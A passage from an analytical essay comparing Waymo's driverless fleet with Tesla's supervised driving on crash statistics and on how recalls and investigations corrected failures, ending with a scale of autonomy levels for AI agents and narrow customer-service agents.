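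The result for San Francisco was much weaker, at 35% fewer crashes. In Austin the rate was 3% higher than for human drivers, but from only two crashes in about half a million miles. Teoh and colleagues had to rely on Waymo for the mileage, and their paper was still awaiting peer review. Teoh and Kidd had also earlier written a checklist of research methods with Waymo's researchers. The paper is still a real check, because the three researchers judged the crashes themselves and chose a different human benchmark.

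The choice of benchmark matters most in San Francisco, where Waymo's figure for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and Teoh and colleagues calculated 1.27. Adjusting for unreported crashes closes only a little of this gap, raising the lower figure to 1.87. The same adjustment raises Teoh and colleagues' figures to about 1.96 in Phoenix and 2.54 in Los Angeles, almost the same as Waymo's 1.95 and 2.49.

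Most of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. Teoh and colleagues used a region that includes Oakland and surrounding areas, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and crashes are more common in dense districts. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle because it compares driving on similar streets, but its claim of 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco depends heavily on that adjustment. Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be about 47% lower than the unadjusted regional figure of 1.27.

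### Empty cars and company-written reports

About half of the 64 crashes in the IIHS study involved a Waymo with nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used federal reports from all operators of driverless cars to estimate that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference in severity between driverless and human-driven crashes. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty driverless car, 44% of those with an occupied one, and 66% of those with human-driven cars.

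Empty seats reduce how often a crash injures someone, but not how often the cars crash. Waymo's best answer to this objection is that its airbag crashes are also 82% below the human benchmark, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car. Passengers might also see the empty seats as a benefit, since a taxi without a driver has one fewer person to injure. More empty driving would offset some of that benefit by adding traffic.

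The wording of operators' crash accounts seems to have made driverless cars look less active than they were. Jang found 26 crashes in which the coded point of contact indicated that the driverless car had struck the other party, and a language model reading only the written accounts identified seven of them. Teoh and colleagues also relied on the written accounts to decide which vehicle did the striking. But when Jang used the coded contact points instead, driverless cars were still the striking vehicle in rear-end crashes less often than human drivers, at about 12% of the human ratio.

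The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. That is the right comparison for judging whether Waymo makes a city safer, but an attentive, sober driver would be harder to beat. The benchmark also includes old cars, which could make Waymo look safer by comparison. To test this, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared liability claims over 25 million driverless miles with claims for human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Waymo had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims, so the age of the cars explains little of its advantage.

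### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla reported 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion miles of supervised driving in the United States and Canada, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. That is one every 5.3 million miles. Electrek reports that Tesla compares this with one every 660,000 miles for the average American driver, which would make supervised driving eight times safer.

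Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. It has no national count of such crashes, so it bases its American average on a federal sample of crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle was towed. Cars are often towed when no airbag has deployed, so the average probably includes crashes that Tesla would not count for its own cars. Tesla also had no suitable split between highways and other roads for the average, so it used the proportions from its own customers' manual driving.

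Philip Koopman, an engineer who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that every new car has. In Tesla's highway figures from November 2025, supervised cars went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, 5.9 times the national average of 1.5 million. Manually driven Teslas with modern safety features went about 5 million miles, so supervised cars went only 1.8 times as far as they did.

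Tesla published a better comparison in *Article 39*, its dossier for European regulators. The dossier compares major collisions per million miles under supervised driving with those in manually driven Teslas that have features such as automatic emergency braking, separately for each of four classes of road. The data cover January to October 2025 in North America.

| Road class | Share of miles, supervised / manual | Supervised | Manual | Ratio (95% interval) |
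|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% / 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 | 0.55 (0.46–0.66) |
| Arterial | 11% / 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 | 0.31 (0.22–0.45) |
| Urban collector | 22% / 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 | 0.50 (0.43–0.59) |
| Local access | 4% / 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 | 0.60 (0.45–0.79) |

Supervised driving has the lower crash rate on every class of road, and chance can't explain the differences. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, also took part in a months-long audit of the data, so this evidence is stronger than the figures on Tesla's website.

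### How a road mix can reverse a comparison

Tesla owners use the company's supervised system mostly on highways, which have fewer crashes per mile than other roads, so comparing its overall crash rate with that of human drivers could be misleading.

| | Freeway | City streets | All roads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 8 crashes in 40 million miles | 48 in 60 million | 56 crashes |
| Supervised system | 20 crashes in 80 million miles | 20 in 20 million | 40 crashes |

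The supervised system has 0.25 crashes per million miles on freeways, compared with 0.20 for the human drivers, and 1.0 on city streets, compared with 0.8. Its crash rate is 25% higher on both kinds of road, but 29% lower overall because it does most of its driving on freeways, where crashes are rarer.

In Tesla's dossier, supervised cars had 0.20 major collisions per million miles across all roads and manually driven cars had 0.51, a reduction of 61%. If the manual drivers had driven the same mix of roads as the supervised cars, their rate would have been 0.39 and the reduction would be 49%. The mix of roads therefore accounts for less than half of Tesla's advantage.

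Other differences could have a similar effect within a class of road. Tesla acknowledges that it couldn't control for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, all of which may influence when an owner turns the system on. Koopman calls the miles driven with the system on "easy miles" and gives the example of sun glare, which can make the system shut off and is also dangerous for a person driving. Owners who pay for the system may also be safer drivers than owners who don't. The supervised cars in the dossier all have Tesla's Hardware 4 computer, so they are newer than many cars in the manual group.

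Tesla's method of recording crashes may also favour the system. Tesla attributes a crash to supervised driving if the system was active at any point in the five seconds before it. NHTSA's reporting window is 30 seconds, and Koopman argues that some drivers take more than five seconds to deal with a surprise. He also knows of several fatal crashes in which, according to Tesla, the car was too badly damaged to send any data. Neither problem seems large enough to account for half of all major collisions, but the selection of easier miles and safer drivers might be. Koopman concludes that the system may or may not be more dangerous than manual driving in comparable conditions.

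The insurance and police data on Nissan and BMW cars showed no clear benefit from partial automation, which is a reason for caution about so large an effect. But those systems were older and did much less than Tesla's. A moderate safety benefit for owners who supervise properly is plausible. Tesla could test this more convincingly by enabling the system for a randomly chosen half of new subscribers and delaying it for the others.

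### Why a good supervised record can't show the machine is ready

Tesla's crash rates, like any from supervised miles, reflect the performance of both the software and the driver. In the dossier, Tesla attributes its rates partly to drivers taking over when necessary and to the monitoring that keeps them attentive.

Supervised cars had about 0.20 major collisions per million miles. If drivers prevented half of the collisions that the software would otherwise have caused, the software alone would have about 0.40 per million miles, roughly the same as manual drivers on the same mix of roads. If drivers prevented nine in ten, the software alone would have 2.0, about five times the manual rate. The published data are consistent with both cases.

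Like Google before it, Waymo estimated what its cars would have done if their trained operators had not taken over, and *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) includes the simulated collisions in its count. The paper covers 6.1 million miles, enough to detect moderate or large differences in the rate of minor crashes but not of severe ones, which are much rarer. Tesla has data from far more miles, so a similar analysis of its owners' takeovers could be much more informative if outsiders could check the simulations.

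Changes over time are also hard to interpret. Tesla reports that from 2024 to 2025 its supervised collision rates fell on all non-highway roads and disengagements became rarer, but the collision rate on highways rose slightly. Better software combined with a less attentive driver could explain the highway increase, but so could chance, since Tesla had far fewer miles in 2024.

The two companies can be roughly compared on roads other than highways. Tesla's supervised cars had 240 major collisions in 706 million miles, or 0.34 per million, while Waymo's driverless cars deployed their own airbags 0.05 times per million miles. Tesla's count also includes collisions that triggered other restraints, such as seat-belt tensioners, and its customers drive on many faster roads than Waymo's taxis do. The human baselines are fairly similar, however, at 0.75 per million miles for manually driven Teslas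 and 1.06 for human drivers in Waymo's cities. Waymo's driverless cars seem to do considerably better than Tesla's supervised ones, although the two figures weren't designed to be compared.

### Tesla's driverless taxis

There is still only a short record for judging whether Tesla's software is ready. Most early crashes in its Robotaxi service happened with a safety monitor aboard. Fortune (2026) reported that by mid-January 2026 the taxis had been in 14 crashes over an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. It compared this with a national rate of one crash per 500,000 miles and concluded that Tesla's taxis crashed eight times as often as human drivers.

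That comparison is unfair to Tesla in two ways. First, most crashes involve more than one vehicle, so an individual car crashes more often than the national number of crashes per mile suggests. Waymo's 2022 figures for human drivers show 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, but 3.3 crashed vehicles. The rate of crashed vehicles is the relevant one for a fleet, and at that rate human drivers would have had two or three police-reported crashes in 800,000 miles. Second, many of Tesla's 14 crashes would never have led to a police report. By March there had been 17, at an average speed of 5.9 mph, according to EVwire, and in several cases another vehicle hit a stopped Tesla.

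Tesla, unlike any other operator, at first blacked out its descriptions of all these crashes. After it released them, Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* concluded that the software wasn't to blame for most, though some were concerning. If only three of the first 14 were comparable with police-reported crashes, Tesla's taxis did about as well as human drivers. If all 14 were, they did about five times worse. The sample is too small to say more, and the monitors may have prevented other crashes.

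By the end of September 2026, Tesla's taxis had driven nearly 2 million miles without a monitor. Teslarati reports that Tesla said in July there had been no notable incidents. Human drivers in Waymo's cities have about 0.21 serious-injury crashes per million miles, or about 0.4 per 2 million miles. A fleet with the same rate would have a 66% chance of driving 2 million miles without a serious-injury crash.

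By the shortcut from the proof calculation, Tesla would need about 14 million miles (3 / 0.21) without a serious-injury crash to show that its taxis are no worse than human drivers. Even the 10 million "autonomous" miles it claimed in December would be too few. For deaths, it would need the 275 million miles calculated earlier. Human drivers would have seven or eight police-reported crashes in 2 million miles, so Tesla could already publish a rough rate of such crashes for its driverless taxis.

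### Remote staff and the edge of the domain

A driverless crash record shows how the software performs without a human driver, but only where and when the company lets it drive. Waymo's 271 million miles all come from Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, so the comparison doesn't cover its ten newer markets. It also doesn't cover freeways, where Waymo has driven too little to compare, or snow, which those cities rarely get. Quartz (2026) mentions analysts' concern that the cars have driven only on pre-mapped urban roads.

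Remote assistants also help the software. An outside audit that Waymo cites found that the assistance programme follows industry practice. At the rate in Waymo's California filings, the assistants help a car roughly once every 200 miles.

Waymo's assistants intervene about 4,900 times per million miles, far more often than its cars crash. If one in a thousand of these interventions prevented a police-reportable crash, the cars would have about five more such crashes per million miles without the assistants, and would be more dangerous than human drivers. The share is probably much lower, because the assistants mostly help cars that have already stopped, which are more likely to block a street than to hit someone. But it can't be determined from the crash record, since Waymo has never run its service without the assistants.

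Tesla told lawmakers that its remote staff may drive a taxi themselves at up to 10 mph, for example to move it out of a dangerous position. Two taxis crashed in Austin while remote staff were driving them, according to *Tesla reveals two Robotaxi crashes involving teleoperators* (2026). Both crashes happened at low speed, with a safety monitor aboard and no passengers. Because people were driving, these crashes are not evidence of how well the software drives.

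Federal reports use one code for both staff who drive a car from a distance and staff who only advise it, and companies fill in the field differently. Cruise entered "remote" for its driverless cars, while Waymo, which also uses remote staff, entered "none". Jang found that counting only the "none" reports from 2021 to 2024 would give 455 Waymo incidents and one from another company. Teoh and colleagues recommend that NHTSA record who was controlling the car immediately before impact and require every operator to report its mileage by month, place and type of supervision. Only Waymo now publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to calculate a crash rate, so the best evidence for the narrow strategy comes from one company.

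## How failures were corrected in the two kinds of fleet

NHTSA's files are the best sources on how a company responded to a failure, which crash rates don't show. A manufacturer that recalls a product has to give NHTSA a dated account of how it found the fault and what it did next. NHTSA can also investigate a suspected defect, starting with a preliminary evaluation and moving to an engineering analysis if its concerns remain. After a recall, it can open a recall query to check whether the remedy worked.

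These files are fuller for Waymo than for Tesla's supervised cars. Waymo conceded its defects and described its response, while NHTSA was still investigating in July 2026 whether Tesla's system had a suspected defect. The companies write the recall chronologies themselves, so reports from police, school districts and passengers are a useful check.

### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Its software detected that the water might be too deep to cross, but it slowed the car without stopping. The same day, Waymo narrowed its approved domain to exclude the places and times where its cars were most likely to meet a flood on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The restriction, made through weather controls and map changes, reached all 3,791 of its driverless cars that day.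 Four days later, Waymo decided to issue a recall.

Nobody stopped the car, but Waymo noticed the failure and contained it across the fleet in less than a day, so *T* in the formula for uncaught errors is less than one.

The containment was incomplete, though. In May, Waymo paused its service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. A restriction based on forecasts and maps will probably miss some water that collects in unexpected places. Stopping the service in a whole city prevents this, but the company loses every ride there.

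The final remedy took much longer. Waymo's recall filing in May did not include one, and NHTSA replied that Waymo had to amend its report to add the missing description. In November, *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*, a summary by the aggregator HeadTopics, still described the technical fix as unfinished.

### Freeway construction zones

Waymo began offering freeway rides in late 2025. Its cars drove into closed lanes and roadworks at least 24 times between April and November 2026. Waymo described the spring events in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) and AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* give matching counts for the autumn.

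| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six cars in Phoenix drive past ramp-closure signs into roadworks |
| From 20 April | Waymo reviews the events and restricts freeway driving while it improves its handling of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into closed lanes |
| 19 May | Waymo withdraws its driverless cars from freeways |
| 16 June | Waymo starts installing new software |
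| 25 June | Waymo starts returning cars to freeways |
| 29 June | All its driverless cars have the new software |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more cars enter closed lanes |
| 6 November | Waymo narrows the domain to reduce its cars' exposure to closures |
| 9 November | Three more cars enter closed lanes |
| 11 November | California bars Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways |
| 17 November | Waymo confirms that it has halted freeway service in its other markets too |
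| 19 November | Waymo files recall 26E086, covering 4,488 vehicles, without a final remedy |

In Phoenix, the cars missed signs for planned roadworks, so Waymo improved how it tracked and reacted to such closures. In the Bay Area a month later, the cars entered the roadworks from the next lane. Waymo attributed this to software that either prioritised avoiding another freeway hazard or failed to recognise the roadworks. Better information about planned closures would not necessarily stop a car from steering between cones to avoid another hazard.

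Passengers could see what was happening but couldn't take the wheel, whereas a Tesla owner who saw the same thing could have braked. Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée in May, told CBS News that there were construction signs and lights and police in the distance, "and it sped up". He thought they were going to die. The police chased the car, which left the highway and drove into a residential neighbourhood.

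Waymo's June remedy included new software that was better at recognising roadworks, gave them more weight against other hazards, and slowed the car when it might already be inside a construction zone. Waymo also gave its remote assistants more ways to help a car that had entered one.

Sources give different dates for Waymo's return to freeways. Waymo's filing gives 25 June, while Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) gives 29 July in Phoenix. Waymo may have driven without paying passengers in the weeks between, although its filing doesn't specify this.

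The events resumed in the autumn. Waymo narrowed its domain on 6 November, and three more cars drove through coned-off roadworks on 9 November. Waymo said none of the 11 autumn events caused a collision or an injury.

On 6 November a Waymo car also tried to pass police cruisers that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco so that workers could clear debris, and officers took some risk to stop it. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down. Freedom Bunker reports that several officers had to block its path with their cruisers, and that the California Highway Patrol said it had no communication with Waymo about the incident.

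California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) restricted Waymo's permits on 11 November. A DMV spokesman told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), that the recurring incursions posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" and had come after earlier restrictions and corrective actions. The order has no end date and will stay in place at least until Waymo shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and similar situations.

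The DMV cited three cars that entered roadworks on US Route 101 near Burlingame. Potter dates the incident to 5 November, before Waymo narrowed its domain. KQED reported on 17 November that it happened the previous week, which would fit the three events of 9 November. If KQED is right, the state acted two days after the narrowing had visibly failed to contain the problem.

Waymo was still working on a remedy on 20 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Until it has one, it is keeping driverless cars off freeways. Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the recall covered the whole driverless fleet.

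### Why a repair is hard to verify

Thirteen cars went wrong in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The count changed little after the June software, but the rate per mile could have fallen a good deal, because the fleet grew between the two periods. Waymo has not published its freeway mileage for either period. The two recalls may also define their events slightly differently.

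The earlier shortcut, three divided by the failure rate to be ruled out, shows why Waymo could hardly have proved its repair in June. Suppose the 13 spring events happened over *M* miles of freeway driving, a rate of 13/*M*. To show that the new software fails no more than a tenth as often, Waymo would need

3 ÷ (0.1 × 13/*M*) ≈ 2.3*M*

miles without a single event. It would have to drive more than twice as far as it had driven while the fault was causing trouble. To show merely that the rate had halved, it would need 0.46*M*.

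Even these distances are too short, because the formula assumes that failures are independent, and 15 of the 24 events happened on three days. If several cars failed at the same roadworks, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to several, and Waymo's cars would need to encounter many more separate closures before the company could trust the repair.

Waymo could supplement the miles with simulations and staged closures. But withdrawing from freeways cut off the best source of evidence, because cars on city streets don't encounter closed freeway lanes. Waymo has kept testing on freeways with trained staff at the wheel, so the narrow operator also uses supervised driving to check whether a repair has worked, with paid staff rather than customers as the supervisors.

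Tesla would have an advantage at this stage because its owners drive so many supervised miles that a new version would encounter many roadworks in its first week.

### School buses

An earlier Waymo repair followed a similar course. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars slowed or stopped for these buses, then drove past before the bus had finished its stop.

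The cause was a feature designed to keep the cars from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. The software in some cars then treated the car as blocking a school bus and moved it out of the way.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, three days before the first police citation. In October its engineers noticed these events becoming more common and identified the cause. On 30 October Waymo decided to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule, and every affected car had it by 17 November, eight weeks after the first event. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault and knew of no collisions.

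NHTSA opened its investigation after a media report of an incident in Atlanta, according to its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). The agency reasoned that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably done the same thing before. Austin's school district recorded 19 violations and Atlanta's schools recorded six, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

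Waymo could have contained the fault sooner by keeping its cars away from schools during pick-up and drop-off. The Austin school district reported five more incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, and asked the company to stop operating around schools at those times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Schools have known addresses and hours, so the restriction would have been easy to specify. Waymo refused the request and did not explain why, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

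On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the remedy was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out that the query is not a finding that the remedy failed. The total number of incidents is not public.

Most incidents came after the remedy, but this is also weaker evidence against it than it appears. The fault was active for about 56 days before the update finished, and another 354 days passed before the query. If NHTSA's count covers that whole period and incidents would otherwise have occurred at a steady rate, a remedy that prevented 80% of them would still leave more incidents after it than before (354 × 0.2 ≈ 71 days' worth at the old rate, against 56). Waymo says it has had no citations since March 2026. The remedy was plainly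 incomplete, but it may have reduced incidents considerably.

Some later incidents may have had other causes. HeadTopics reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus, then drove on after a remote agent wrongly confirmed that no children were present. A software update to the car wouldn't have prevented that. Waymo's recall fixed the specific fault its engineers had diagnosed, but parents and police care about every way a car can pass a stopped bus.

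### A police officer's hand signal

Waymo's other recall of 19 November involved a danger the company can't map. On 8 May 2026 a police officer directing traffic at a junction signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Cross traffic then briefly blocked its view of the officer, the junction looked clear, and the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies.

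Waymo began updating its 4,488 cars in mid-September and finished on 6 November, 182 days after the crash. There is no report that it restricted the domain in the meantime. Doing so would have been difficult, since officers direct traffic wherever a signal fails or a crash blocks the road. As in the earlier example of low sun behind a cyclist, a company can't exclude a condition that may occur at any junction, so Waymo couldn't contain the problem until it had updated the cars.

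Crashes of this kind are probably rare, so *r* in the formula would be small. But Waymo could respond quickly to the flood and the May freeway events only because it could exclude driving in certain forecast weather or on a certain type of road.

### Cruise and disclosure

All four stages also depend on the operator being honest with the people who can stop it. The standard example is a crash in October 2023, when a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

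California's DMV said that Cruise at first showed it video only up to the initial stop. Cruise disputed this, but in 2024 it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. Cruise lost its deployment permit and its permit to test without a human operator, according to a California State Assembly paper.

The operator of a driverless fleet has the recordings, the software logs and often the only detailed account of an incident. This helps it notice failures quickly but also lets it hide them. The threat of losing its permit gives it a strong reason to disclose them.

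### Tesla's cars in glare, fog and dust

When glare, fog or airborne dust blinds the cameras of a Tesla using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), the software's degradation detection system is supposed to recognise the problem and warn the driver. NHTSA suspects that it often doesn't, or does so too late.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, after reports of four crashes. It upgraded this to an engineering analysis on 18 March 2026, having identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It estimated that the investigation covered 2.41 million cars. In the crashes it had reviewed, the system gave no alert about its cameras until immediately before the impact, if at all. In further crashes found in Tesla's responses, the system had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

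Tesla reported the fatal crash of 28 November 2023 to NHTSA seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the detection system the next day. When a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day. Waymo knew at once because it was operating the car. Tesla may have taken months to learn that its software was on, particularly if the crash prevented the car from sending data.

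Tesla also told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying and analysing such crashes uniformly. NHTSA believes that Tesla may have under-reported them as a result, so even billions of supervised miles may not have given the company a reliable count of these crashes.

The update is difficult to assess because in March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed it or which cars had it. By Tesla's own analysis, it might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it at the time. Tesla had also said on an earnings call in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon-counting", eliminated the trouble with glare.

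On 2 July 2026 Waymo amended its freeway recall to report that all its driverless cars had received the new software by 29 June. The same day, in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asked Tesla which hardware and software versions had the photon-counting update, which could use it, whether it works differently on different computers, and whether each crashed car had it. Tesla may well have known the answers, and it had no recall filing to complete because it had not conceded a defect. But after more than 20 months of investigation, NHTSA still lacked clear information about which cars had been changed.

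In the same letter, NHTSA asked for everything connected to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considered relevant to the limits of relying on cameras. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in 2021. If the missing radar is part of the cause, software can only partly fix the fault, though it could limit its effects by preventing the system from driving in such conditions.

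NHTSA also thinks that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system was struggling or that they had to step in. This failure is particularly bad for supervised driving because glare and fog blind the cameras and also make it harder for the driver to see, so the driver and the software are likely to make errors at the same time. The files don't show how many drivers took over in time, and there could be thousands for each crash.

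### Red lights and the Autopilot recall

In October 2025 NHTSA opened another investigation, into supervised Teslas that ran red lights or drove on the wrong side of the road. In one example, which closely resembles the tram-signal case, several Teslas had run the light at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. State authorities helped establish that the failure was repeatable there, and Tesla then acted to correct it at that junction.

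Tesla can contain a local fault in privately owned cars once somebody identifies where it occurs, but in Joppa outside investigators had to help connect the separate incidents.

In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars because Autopilot's controls might not have been enough to keep drivers attentive while supervising it. The remedy was a remote update that added alerts and checks. NHTSA opened a recall query in April 2024 after cars with the update crashed. One of its concerns was that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and drivers could easily reverse that part.

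Tesla can update the software in millions of cars without garage visits, so its updates are nearly as convenient as Waymo's. The Autopilot remedy was weaker because part of it depended on a setting that owners controlled, which taxi passengers don't have.

### The four stages compared

| | Waymo: flooded road | Waymo: freeway closures | Waymo: school buses | Tesla: low visibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
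| **Catching** | Nobody on board | Nobody on board could; police blocked a car in a related incident | Nobody on board; a remote agent reportedly made one error worse | Driver could intervene; nine crashes got through, number caught unknown |
| **Noticing** | Same day, 20 April 2026 | Review began 20 April 2026, nine days after the first event | Monitoring found the first event on 22 September 2025 | Tesla reported the November 2023 fatal crash in June 2024 |
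| **Containing** | Same day, but more cars entered floods by May | One day in May; in the autumn, a partial limit on 6 November and a full halt by 17 November | No restriction near schools; software reached all cars by 17 November 2025 | Tesla began an update in June 2024; in July 2026 NHTSA was still asking which cars had which changes |
| **Curing** | No final remedy in the May 2026 filing | June software, then 11 more events; new remedy in development in November | Recall query open since 6 November 2026 | Update might have affected three of nine crashes; engineering analysis open since March 2026 |

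Waymo's advantage is clearest in containing a failure, and it comes mostly from owning its cars. Waymo stated in each of its filings that it did not need to notify owners or dealers because it owned every affected vehicle. It could tell NHTSA which cars had which software and ground them without asking anyone. Tesla would have to reach more than 500 times as many cars, with different computers, and persuade their owners to accept the update and any loss of function. An owner who has paid for software that drives in fog may resent losing it, whereas a taxi company can reroute its cars.

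A company that owns its fleet can carry out a decision quickly, but it still has to make the decision. In May, Waymo took its cars off freeways the day after seven of them had driven into closed lanes. In the autumn, eight more events occurred before it imposed a partial restriction, and it halted the service in other states only after California had acted. Containment took one day in May and several weeks in the autumn, with the same fleet and the same controls. Waymo may have thought that the June software had mostly worked and that the remaining events were isolated. It may also have been reluctant to lose the freeway rides again.

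California could make Waymo correct failures because the company needs a state permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules adopted in April that let the department restrict one part of a company's operations, after which the company must show that it has corrected the problem. Local officials can also use geofences to limit access to some areas during emergencies, ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports. A car that its owner must supervise needs no such permit in California. NHTSA must instead build a case that the product is defective, and the first stage of that process for the low-visibility crashes took 17 months. California barred Waymo from freeways after incidents without a collision, while owners could keep using Tesla's system after nine crashes, partly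 because the driver's legal role is to prevent them.

A supervisor also limits the damage when every car has the same fault. Waymo's August 2025 release gave thousands of taxis the same fault in handling school buses, and nobody on board could override it. During a blackout in San Francisco that December, Waymo's taxis stalled at dark traffic lights. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them, and one emergency vehicle was held up for 40 minutes, according to HeadTopics. Tesla's software can spread a fault just as widely, and to many more cars, but its owners could have driven through those junctions themselves, so the cars would not all have stopped at once, though some owners would have driven badly.

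If supervised cars had met the freeway closures, many drivers would probably have steered away, because cones, flashing lights and workers are easy to see. Drivers would probably have helped less in the low-visibility crashes, where the hazards were hard to see. A driver can correct an obvious, slowly developing error sooner than even a company that contains the failure within a day. She adds much less when she can't see or doesn't expect the error, so the speed of the company's response matters more in those cases.

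Neither Waymo nor Tesla has a good record of fixing failures permanently. Waymo's freeway fix was followed by 11 more events, its school-bus fix is under review, and Tesla's update might have changed the outcome in a third of the known low-visibility crashes. Repeat failures are easier to see at Waymo, because when a supervised car repeats a mistake after an update, the only trace may be the driver tapping the brake.

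Tesla's taxis could eventually provide a fairer comparison, since one company would be correcting related software in both kinds of fleet. On 9 October 2026, NHTSA opened a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026). The petition concerns about 1,000 cars, and its evidence included three videos from social media. Tesla could restrict its taxis around schools in a day. If its customers' supervised cars have the same fault, the time Tesla takes to change them would show how much of Waymo's speed in correcting failures comes from owning its fleet.

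## Which strategy AI agent products follow

AI agent companies can follow either of the driving strategies, and they can switch between them more easily than carmakers can. Some agents on sale in 2025 and 2026 do one defined job alone, like Waymo's taxis. Others take on almost any task while the user approves their actions, much as a Tesla owner supervises her car. But many general assistants have since come to work with much less supervision on as wide a range of tasks as before. Classifying these products requires a scale for the user's role, like SAE's scale for drivers.

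### Five roles for the user

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's autonomy as the extent to which its developers designed it to operate without the user's involvement. They name their five levels after the user's role and illustrate them all with the same request, to find out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. The model and its tools stay the same at every level.

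| Level and role | What the user does | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Plans the work, searches, reads and analyses the data | Suggests search terms, summarises a report or completes code on request |
| 2, collaborator | Edits the plan, keeps some tasks for herself, takes over the agent's work if it goes wrong | Reads and summarises its share of the reports, and tells her when a paywall blocks it |
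| 3, consultant | Comments on the plan and the findings, but can't take over | Plans and does the work, stopping to ask which topics to explore further |
| 4, approver | Supplies a password or access key, confirms the format of the report | Decides everything else, including which data to use |
| 5, observer | Reads the activity log and can only shut the agent down | Delivers a finished report |

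As with the SAE levels, an agent's level reflects a design choice and doesn't measure ability. A developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before every action, or let a weak one run alone on a simple task. Feng and colleagues think level 4 suits work with many low-stakes decisions. They suggest that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, except when the agent works in a closed environment or human intervention would make the result worse.

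A person who approves every command is far more involved than Feng's "approver," who hears from the agent only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential. A user who turns off all the prompts but can still interrupt the agent isn't quite an observer.

The scale also doesn't measure breadth. A program that sorts invoices and an agent that can use any website may both leave the user as an observer, so the comparison needs a second axis, as it did for cars. Feng and colleagues suggest connecting the two through certificates. An independent body would certify the highest level at which an agent may operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment, and the developer would have to renew the certificate after changing any of them. The certificate would resemble the permit that a robotaxi company needs in California.

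### Narrow agents that work alone

Companies already sell agents similar to the refund agent in the opening example. In 2023 Intercom, which makes customer-service software, began charging for its agent Fin by the resolved conversation. Fin answers questions using the client company's help pages and records, and passes the conversation to staff when it can't help or when the customer asks for a person. Intercom earns nothing from conversations Fin doesn't resolve, so it has a reason to make Fin more reliable. But a conversation also counted as resolved if the customer left without asking for more help, and some of those customers had probably given up.

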